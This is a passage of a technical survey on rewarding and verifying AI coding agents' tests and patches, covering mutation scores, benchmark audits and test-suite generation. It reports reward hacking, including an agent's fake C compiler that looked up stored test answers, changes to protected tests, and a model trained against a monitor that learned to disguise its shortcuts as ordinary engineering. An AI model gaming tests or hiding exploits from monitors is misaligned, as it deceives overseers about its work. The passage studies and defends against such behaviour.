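An earlier version of the code had `>=` instead of `>`, so a list of exactly ten items, at ten per page, got a link to an empty second page. An agent might test that 25 items need links and 5 don't. It might also test that ten items don't need links.

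A fail-to-pass reward gives 1 if the agent's tests fail on the old version and pass on the corrected one. A coverage reward is the share of lines that the tests run. For a mutation score, software makes copies of the correct code, called mutants, and puts one small fault in each. The score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. Here, five mutants might change `>` to `>=`, `<=` or `!=`, or reverse one of the two return values.

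| Tests | Fail-to-pass reward | Coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-and-5 test | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| Ten-item test | 1 | 67% | 60% |
| Both | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The 25-and-5 test runs every line but misses the boundary fault, because `>` and `>=` give different results only when the compared values are equal. As with ports, an agent rewarded for coverage has no reason to add the ten-item test. Adding it would raise the mutation score, though, because it would catch the one surviving mutant, which contains this fault.

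The fail-to-pass reward has the opposite weakness. It gives the ten-item test full marks, even though that test would also pass if the function never showed any links.

### SWT-Bench and the single known bug

*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reverses SWE-bench to apply the fail-to-pass rule to tests written by agents. The agent gets the issue and the old code, and writes tests that reproduce the problem. The evaluators run these tests before and after applying the reference patch. The agent succeeds if at least one test goes from failing to passing and none fails on the repaired code. The benchmark keeps 1,983 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, excluding those whose reference patch didn't reliably pass its own tests.

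They also measure change coverage, which is the share of the patch's executable lines that the new tests run, whether or not the existing tests also run them. It counts removed lines in the old code and added lines in the new code. The existing tests covered about 70% of the lines in the code that needed patching but did not catch the bugs.

In 2024, SWE-agent's tests reproduced more issues than tests from methods that didn't use agents, although its developers had built it to repair code. The tests also helped check SWE-agent's own repairs. When one of its tests failed on the old code and passed after a repair, that repair was more than twice as likely to be correct as SWE-agent's repairs in general.

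Those models are long out of date, but the benchmark is still in use. In June, OpenHands (2026) used it for the testing category of its model leaderboard, alongside SWE-bench for issue fixing and Commit0 for new software.

A fail-to-pass reward can also reject a good test. Suppose a user files an issue requesting an error when the page size is zero, without specifying the type. The agent writes a test for a `ValueError`, but the maintainer's patch raises a custom `PageSizeError`, so the test fails on the repaired code and gets no reward. This is the naming problem in reverse, because the agent has to guess what the maintainer's code will do.

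### Stubs and rubrics in SWE Atlas

The 90 test-writing tasks in SWE Atlas start from a description of the behavior to test rather than from a bug. The agent also gets a script for running the tests. It adds its tests and lists them in a manifest file, which a model checks for accuracy. The grading software runs the listed tests on the working code, then replaces the body of the tested functions with a stub, such as `return 0`, and runs the tests again. The tests must pass the first time and fail the second. A judge also marks an average of 17 rubric items per task, but only the items about which cases the tests cover affect the score.

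The stub is a much cruder fault than the mutants above. If `needs_links` always returned `False`, the 25-and-5 test would fail, as it should. The ten-item test would pass, so the check would reject it if it were submitted alone, even though it is the only one that catches the boundary bug. Raghavendra and colleagues call the check coarse and combine it with the rubric, which could require a test with exactly ten items.

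Still, the stub catches tests that check very little. One task in paperless-ngx, a document manager, involved a function that processes email. GPT-5.4 tested it on two messages that had already been read, and checked that the function returned 0 and left both in place. A stub that only returns 0 also passes this test. The experts' tests used cases with visible effects, such as deleting two of three messages.

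GPT-5.4 in Codex passed the most tasks, at 44.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.3% in mini-SWE-agent but only 38.5% in Claude Code. Models generally passed the stub check 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the mandatory rubric items. They mostly tested what a function should do and rarely what it should leave unchanged. The stronger models wrote fewer, better-chosen tests.

The successful tests by GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 shared only about a tenth of their added lines with the experts' tests. The checks therefore accept very different ways of testing the same behavior, which a comparison with a reference solution would reject.

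### Whole test suites from a specification

In *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), agents write a complete test suite for a program they can't see or run, using only a written specification. The 165 command-line programs come from ProgramBench, and their specifications have a median length of about 5,600 words.

To measure the strength of a suite, the team made an average of 74 mutants per program. They picked six reference tests for each section of the specification and, for each test, had an agent modify the program to break the behavior the test checks, so that the test would fail. They kept the three best mutants per section, refined them, and dropped any that failed more than 20% of the unrelated tests. Of the final mutants, 73% failed exactly one reference test, so a few broad checks in an agent's suite can't detect many of them.

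This is fair only if the specification is precise, so the team had agents write programs and tests from each draft, then corrected the draft wherever it had caused a failure. They repeated this until fewer than 5% of the failures in the generated tests came from the specification.

A test is valid if it passes on the original program. Only valid tests count toward the mutation score, because a test that always fails would otherwise appear to detect every mutant. The last column of the table shows how many of the reference tests passed when the same model wrote the program instead.

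| Model | Mutation score | Valid tests | Cost per suite | Reference tests passed by its own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | $10.56 | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | $2.18 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | $1.63 | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | $0.89 | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | $0.14 | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | $0.03 | 65.4% |

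Agents often tested a feature but not the combinations of inputs that would expose a fault. For example, the search command in ast-grep accepts several files, and one mutant ignored every file after the first. Opus 5 tested the command with two files and caught the fault, but GPT-5.6 Sol used only one. Other tests checked the output too weakly. When another mutant of ast-grep produced a script for the wrong shell, Opus 5 missed it because its test only checked that the script was long and mentioned some commands.

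Low effort explains the low scores better than a lack of information does. Letting Sol run the original program raised its share of valid tests from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score only from 37.7% to 38.1%. By contrast, increasing its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest raised its mutation score from 31.3% to 46.5%. Sol also wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain. But even the combined suites of Opus 5, Sol and Gemini missed 41% of the mutants.

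Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. The comparison between the mutation score and the last column exaggerates this somewhat, because the reference tests include easy ones, while the team deliberately chose faults that very few tests detect. A more direct measure would be how often an agent's tests expose the mistakes in its own program.

These conditions are also better than most agents will have in practice. On 30 programs with extensive documentation, Sol scored 25.5% when given the benchmark's specification and 4.0% when given the developers' documentation.

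### Rewarding only new detections

Training on mutation scores has so far used much smaller units than whole programs. In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write tests for single Python functions. They started from CodeRM-8B, which other researchers had already trained to write tests. CodeRM-8B's tests tended to be repetitive, and the first five typically accounted for over 85% of a 20-test suite's mutation score.

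MIST-RL therefore rewards a test only for mutants that no earlier test in the suite has detected. The reward for test number *t* depends on the result:

- If the test fails on the correct code, it gets a fixed penalty.
- If it passes but detects nothing new, it gets −0.5 × e^(*t*/10), so repetition costs more later in the suite.
- If it detects new mutants, it gets 0.05 × quality + β × the weighted number of new mutants. Quality measures how specific the test's checks are, and mutants in more complex code have more weight.

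The paper gives β as 3 in one place and 1 in another. If β is 1, the weights are equal, and the small quality term is left out, the 25-and-5 test earns a reward of 4 for `needs_links`. The ten-item test then earns 1 for the remaining mutant. A third test, with 30 items, detects nothing new and earns −0.67.

The main formula for the whole suite's reward adds these values and divides the sum by the square root of the number of tests. The 25-and-5 test alone earns 4, but adding the ten-item test lowers the total to 5 ÷ √2, or 3.54, so the model would earn more by stopping before it catches the boundary fault. The paper's step-by-step algorithm leaves out the division, so the longer suite earns 5, more than the single test.

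Training compares eight suites for each function and reinforces the ones with above-average rewards. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the mutation score was 74.0%, compared with 45.5% for CodeRM-8B, and suites averaged 6.1 tests instead of 7.6. On two other sets, the score was about nine points higher. Without the restriction to new detections, the HumanEval+ score was 65.1%. Without the penalty for repetition, suites averaged 14.2 tests.

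One of the new model's tests caught a boundary fault much like the one in `needs_links`. The function being tested checks whether rotating a list can put it in order, and the mutant skipped rotations by one position. CodeRM-8B tested longer lists that needed other rotations, but the new model tested `[2, 1]`, which exposed the fault.

The practical benefit was smaller than the mutation scores suggest. Zhu and colleagues used the tests to choose the best of ten candidate solutions to each HumanEval+ problem. The choice was correct for 48.8% of the problems, compared with 45.7% when CodeRM-8B wrote the tests, a difference of five problems out of 164. With 20 candidates, the difference was two problems.

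### Credit for single tests and a bonus for short suites

In *Ockhamareto*, Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) have the model write the entire test suite in one response. A single score wouldn't show which tests were useful, so they reward the suite and its tests separately.

suite quality = 0.2 × share of tests that pass on the correct code + 0.8 × mutation score

A suite also gets a bonus unless another of the eight suites for the same function has higher quality with no more tests, or fewer tests with no lower quality. The bonus is 0.15, plus up to 0.15 more for shorter suites. Adding a third test with 30 items to the two useful tests for `needs_links` would lengthen the suite without improving its quality, so it would lose its bonus if the two-test version were also among the eight.

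For each test that passes on the correct code, the training algorithm adds a separate credit to the words and symbols that make up the test:

credit = 0.5 × (share of mutants this test detects first − average share per test in the suite)

| Test, in order | Mutants detected first | Share | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-and-5 test | 4 | 0.80 | +0.23 |
| Ten-item test | 1 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| 30-item test | 0 | 0.00 | −0.17 |

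The ten-item test gets negative credit even though it is the only one that catches the original bug. If it came first, it would detect three mutants and get +0.13. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this method favors earlier tests. The suite's score can offset the negative credit because it rises when the suite catches the boundary fault.

The team trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on about 10,500 Python functions and evaluated them on 2,126 others, counting only the first five tests in each suite. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, improved from 14.5% to 49.9%, using an average of 2.6 tests. The team's own version of MIST-RL, trained from the same model, reached 31.3% with 4.7 tests. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, improved from 30.5% to 61.0%.

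The gains extend to naturally occurring bugs as well as planted ones. On a set of programming contest problems, the smallest model's tests caught 44.6% of incorrect solutions written by people, compared with 32.4% for MIST-RL. This is better evidence of practical value than another mutation score.

But only 68.8% of the smallest model's tests and 60.1% of the largest model's passed on the correct code. Correctness has a weight of only 0.2 in the suite's quality score, so a suite can score well with some wrong tests if the others catch enough mutants. Removing the credit for single tests raised correctness to 77.1% but lowered the mutation score to 41.2%. Tests that are wrong this often would reject many correct solutions if they were used to grade another agent's work. Running them on correct code first would identify the bad ones, but new software has no correct version yet.

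The preference for short suites could also be a problem for larger programs. In a sample of 100 functions, tests after the third usually added little benefit, but three functions justified 12 to 14 tests. A function's length didn't predict how many tests it needed. The smallest Ockhamareto model never wrote more than six tests in the main evaluation. Agents already write too few tests in TestSuiteBench.

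### Invisible faults and tests tied to one program

Some mutants behave exactly like the original. Suppose a function returns `a` if `a > b` and otherwise returns `b`. Changing `>` to `>=` only affects which of two equal numbers it returns, so no ordinary test can detect the change. A perfect mutation score is then impossible, and a suite that scores 80% on one function may be better than a suite that scores 90% on another. The problem is smaller when training compares suites for the same function, since the undetectable mutants are the same for all of them.

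MIST-RL removes some of these mutants with simple rules, such as checking that a changed constant has a new value, but that rule wouldn't catch the `>=` example. TestSuiteBench avoids the problem by keeping only mutants that fail a reference test. This risks keeping faults so narrow that only one exact input triggers them. To reduce that risk, the team told its agents to change the program's logic, and removed mutants that depended on particular inputs. For comparison, the team also made some mutants without that instruction. One of these was for hostctl, a tool for managing website addresses, and its fault appeared only with the three addresses used in the reference test.

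A more serious problem for training is that a test can detect a mutant without checking what the program does. The models in MIST-RL and Ockhamareto can see the function's code, so they could write a test that checks whether the source code matches the original text. That test would pass on the correct code and fail on every mutant, even those that behave the same as the original. This one test would earn the highest possible reward in Ockhamareto, but it would also fail after any harmless refactoring.

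Running the tests on a second correct version would expose this. For `needs_links`, the second version could be just `return n > size`, which behaves the same way. A test that passes on the original but fails on this version depends on how the code is written, so it should get no reward. Neither MIST-RL's reward nor Ockhamareto's includes this check.

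## Are features and open-ended tasks harder to reward than bug fixes?

An agent that writes tests can earn a high score with tests that only the original code would pass. Human developers also write such tests, unintentionally, because they are testing the change they have just made. These tests do more harm when there are many other correct ways to make the change.

A bug report usually specifies what the program should do. If 25 items at ten per page should make three pages, every correct fix produces three pages, however the agent writes it. A feature request leaves more undecided. Users who ask for a label under each page haven't chosen between "21 to 25 of 25" and "Items 21–25 (25 total)", or decided whether an empty list needs a label. A test for the maintainer's exact text rejects every other choice, even those that satisfy the request.

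A looser test could require only that the label contain the numbers 21 and 25. It would accept both designs, but it would also accept "Page 21 of 25", which is wrong. Putting the exact wording in the request would avoid both errors, but it would leave the agent less to decide, as supplying the interface does.

### How errors add up when most attempts fail

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at bug fixes and gets half right. The verifier rejects 5% of correct attempts and accepts 5% of wrong ones. It rewards 475 correct attempts and 25 wrong ones, so 95% of rewarded attempts are correct.

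Now suppose the agent makes 1,000 attempts at features and gets only 100 right. The tests reject 30% of the correct attempts and still accept 5% of the wrong ones. The verifier rewards 70 correct attempts and 45 wrong ones, so only 61% of the rewarded attempts are correct. The table adds two more cases, and all its rates are invented.

| Case | Attempts that are correct | False rejects | False accepts | Rewarded attempts that are correct |
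|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 50% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| Features, equally good verifier | 10% | 5% | 5% | 68% |
| Features, strict tests | 10% | 30% | 5% | 61% |
| Features, loose tests | 10% | 5% | 15% | 41% |

Difficulty alone accounts for 27 of the 34 points between 95% and 61%, and the extra false rejects account for the other seven. When 900 of 1,000 attempts are wrong, even a small rate of false accepts produces many bad rewards. A very hard set of bug fixes would have the same problem. For features, the problem would shrink as models improved, at least until developers moved on to harder features.

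If the strict tests were loosened until they rejected only 5% of correct attempts, the share of rewarded attempts that are correct would rise above 61% only if the tests accepted less than about 7% of wrong attempts. If they accepted 15%, most rewarded attempts would be wrong.

The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly across tasks, but real errors aren't. An average false reject rate of 30% could mean that three tasks in ten reject nearly every reasonable solution, so the model learns almost nothing from them, while the other seven work well.

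### Bug-fix tests are often wrong too

The 5% error rates in the first case are optimistic. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes the audit that SWE-Bench ProMax cites. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the tasks, including needlessly specific tests in 35.5% and tests of unmentioned behavior in 18.8%.

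In one task, the maintainers of sympy, a mathematics library, had used one pull request to fix three problems with a function. The description covered one of the problems, but the tests covered all three.

OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 often failed them, so 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. If all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed.

Flawed tests can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from a newer version of Django.

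OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that software had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. After investigator agents examined the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the total at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks, so the other 445 could also contain flaws.

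Training collections usually get less scrutiny than benchmarks. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, the full collection behind SWE-Gym Lite. Of the 2,001 tasks whose tests they judged, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable solution. In one training set, 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts had such a test, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. A low pass rate can therefore come from bad tests as well as difficult tasks.

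False accepts were also common. The team repaired or removed tasks with over-strict tests, then drew a new training set from the remaining tasks. About half of the model's attempts at these tasks passed, as in the invented bug-fix case. But at least 26.1% of the distinct passing patches were wrong, so at most 74% were correct, compared with 95% in the invented case.

### Looking for a difference between task types

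A search for error rates split by task type found none, so the evidence that features are worse is indirect. Some of it comes from *AInsteinBench* (2025), a benchmark built from scientific software. Experts reviewed each task and added documentation when the intention was sound but the description was incomplete. They did this most often for feature requests, but the account of the review doesn't include rates.

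*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) compares two benchmarks with different shares of bug fixes. Two language models read each task's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable solution would pass. Both models flagged tests as too strict in 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of SWE-bench Pro tasks. On separate tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those with sound tests.

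By one count, bug fixes make up 87.0% of Verified and 47.3% of Pro. If bug fixes had the same flag rate in both benchmarks, and so did other tasks, the rates would be about 19% for bug fixes and 49% for other tasks. That assumption is doubtful because human reviewers had already removed many bad tasks from Verified, while Pro's descriptions include extra requirements and interfaces that should make its tests fairer. The direction of the difference fits the argument, but the difference could have other causes.

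Whether a task is labelled a feature or a bug fix also matters less than how much the request leaves unspecified. One of the flawed Verified tasks is to make Pylint's diagram tool use type hints, the notes in Python code that give the type of a value. This reads more like a feature request than a bug report. The task also has the naming problem, because its tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the description never mentions.

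Aggarwal and Hu's attempt to loosen the tests shows the risk of accepting incorrect patches. After Claude Opus 5.5 relaxed the over-strict requirements, 61% of the 2,186 patches that had failed on the flagged tasks passed, though not all of these were necessarily correct. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had criticized, 29% of the failed patches on those tasks also passed.

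Open-ended tasks also bring other kinds of errors. A detector flagged about 30% of solutions on GSO as reward hacks. On ProgramBench, some agents looked up the source code when they had internet access. Vibe Code Bench's browser agent disagreed with human reviewers on about 14% of substeps. These findings measure different things, so they don't show which type of task has the worst verifier.

### SpecBench and features that work only alone

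Larger tasks are also harder to reward because tests of individual features may miss failures that occur when users combine those features. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 programs that agents built from a specification, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agent could run visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features in ways the specification required.

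The measure is simple:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores averaged 43 to 48 points. Weaker models had larger gaps, although their visible scores were about as high.

The gap also tended to grow with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation. One likely reason larger programs had larger gaps is that the number of combinations of features grows faster than the number of features. Ten features make 45 pairs, while 40 make 780.

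Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but most of the failures they describe look like ordinary incomplete work. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Selecting, joining and grouping data each worked separately but failed when a query combined them. The visible tests falsely accept such work even when the agent makes no attempt to cheat.

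Deliberate exploits were rare, but the search software could choose them over real solutions. In one run, an agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a fake one that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The software chose the fake because it had the higher visible score. A training algorithm that used that score as its reward would also favor the fake.

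Adding combined tests to the visible set didn't reliably narrow the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler. SpecBench shows that a verifier can become much less reliable as the work gets larger, even when the specification is clear. It can't show that building software is harder to reward than fixing bugs, because it has no bug-fixing tasks.

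### Writing a second solution to test the tests

Running the tests on a reference patch shows only that they accept one solution. Reflection, an AI company, describes a stronger check in its *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026). An agent checks whether the tests require anything that the description and existing code don't support. Where practical, it also writes another reasonable solution and runs the tests on it. For the paging label, it might write "Items 21–25 (25 total)". If the tests rejected this, the task would need a clearer description or fairer tests.

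A second agent looks for false accepts by listing what the task requires before it sees the hidden tests, then trying to write incomplete solutions that pass those tests. Reflection discards tasks that fail these checks. It also makes feature tasks by removing features from working code, much as FeatureBench does, and grades them with hidden integration tests designed to allow other implementations. Its description of the checks doesn't include how many tasks they removed or how much they improved training.

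Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of a similar check in their audit of SWE-Gym. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol marked suspicious requirements in the tests, and agents wrote alternative solutions that violated them. The models judged whether each alternative was reasonable. In 33 of 45 sampled cases, two human reviewers working separately both found that the task left the tested detail open.

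Some tasks needed only one more sentence in the description. For a task from the testing library moto, this raised the model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed when audited again. A similar audit might reject feature tasks even more often, and those that pass could be the ones that leave the agent the fewest choices.

The team then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 audited tasks and compared it with the same model trained on 512 original tasks of similar difficulty. The audited tasks raised its score by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Just replacing the tasks that the model never solved brought no such gain. Those tasks rarely affected training, since every attempt at them scored zero. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved did more harm, because they rewarded attempts that happened to match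 an unstated detail.

New tests that caught about a quarter of the false accepts made no detectable difference to the final scores, even though false accepts caused most of the harm in the arithmetic above. One possible reason is that three-quarters of the false accepts remained. Another is that many wrong patches may contain unrelated mistakes that don't teach the model a repeatable shortcut.

### Repairing environments during training

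A shortcut that works on many tasks is a different matter. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, a November paper from Tencent, describe a system that repairs the verifier when a model exploits it:

1. The verifier scores each attempt as usual, even if it looks suspicious.
2. Software examines how the passing solutions ran, looking for signs such as changes to protected tests.
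3. A second model proposes a repair to the environment.
4. The system accepts the repair only if it leaves the task statement and existing test checks intact, the exploit now fails, and known good solutions still pass.

Later attempts use the repaired environment. The model earns the reward for an exploit once, but gains nothing by disguising the exploit in its explanation. When the researchers instead penalized attempts that a monitoring model flagged after reading the full output, the trained model learned to describe its shortcuts as ordinary engineering.

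A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 256 repositories with deliberate loopholes. Without any defense, 36.9% of attempts during training were reward hacks. Online repair cut this to 0.06%. It also raised the share of 120 new tasks that the model solved honestly at least once in eight attempts from 21.7% to 46.7%. Giving zero reward to attempts flagged by the same detector raised that share to only 38.3%, partly because this also penalized some valid but slow solutions.

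These results probably overstate the benefit for ordinary training. The repositories contained planted loopholes, and the model had seen 3,000 examples of reward hacking before reinforcement learning began. The tasks also involved a single round of edits, whereas agents usually build features over long sessions.

One experiment came closer to the problem of incomplete tests, using 32 tasks with only two or three test cases each. The system searched for new inputs on which passing solutions gave different outputs. In the paging library, a list of 21 items would distinguish rounding up from rounding to the nearest whole number. The system then added a test for that input, with the expected output taken from the reference solution. This reduced reward hacking on those tasks from 22.3% to 2.1%.

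For a feature, however, two reasonable solutions may behave differently. If one leaves an empty list without a label and the other prints "0 of 0", using the reference solution to decide which is correct could turn the maintainer's choice into a new over-strict test. Requiring other known good solutions to pass would help only if they include both designs. The system never changes the task statement, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that an underspecified statement may still need human review.

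### Generating a verifier when none exists

Many requests come with no tests or reference solution. In *Veritas*, a November 2026 paper from a team mostly at ByteDance, Zhang, Bai and colleagues had an agent write the verifier using only the task and the starting environment. They told the agent what evidence the verifier would have, such as the final files or a record of the conversation. They also gave it general advice, such as checking an error's type instead of its exact message. When the verifier could see the conversation, they added a library of rules for fields such as finance and airlines.

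They compared the generated verifiers with official ones, after checking the official verdicts for errors. On the chance-corrected score, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A missing verdict counts as wrong. All the systems in the table used the model GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Best of seven other systems | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (mostly bug fixes) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
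| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The generated verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. If 10% of an agent's attempts were correct, and a verifier accepted 45% of those and an assumed 5% of the wrong ones, only half of the rewarded attempts would be correct.

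Most of the solutions in the comparison were artificial, such as a reference patch with one line missing, and real attempts may be harder to judge. The team plans to test the verifiers inside a self-improvement loop but hasn't yet, so the verifiers' effect on what a model learns is unknown.
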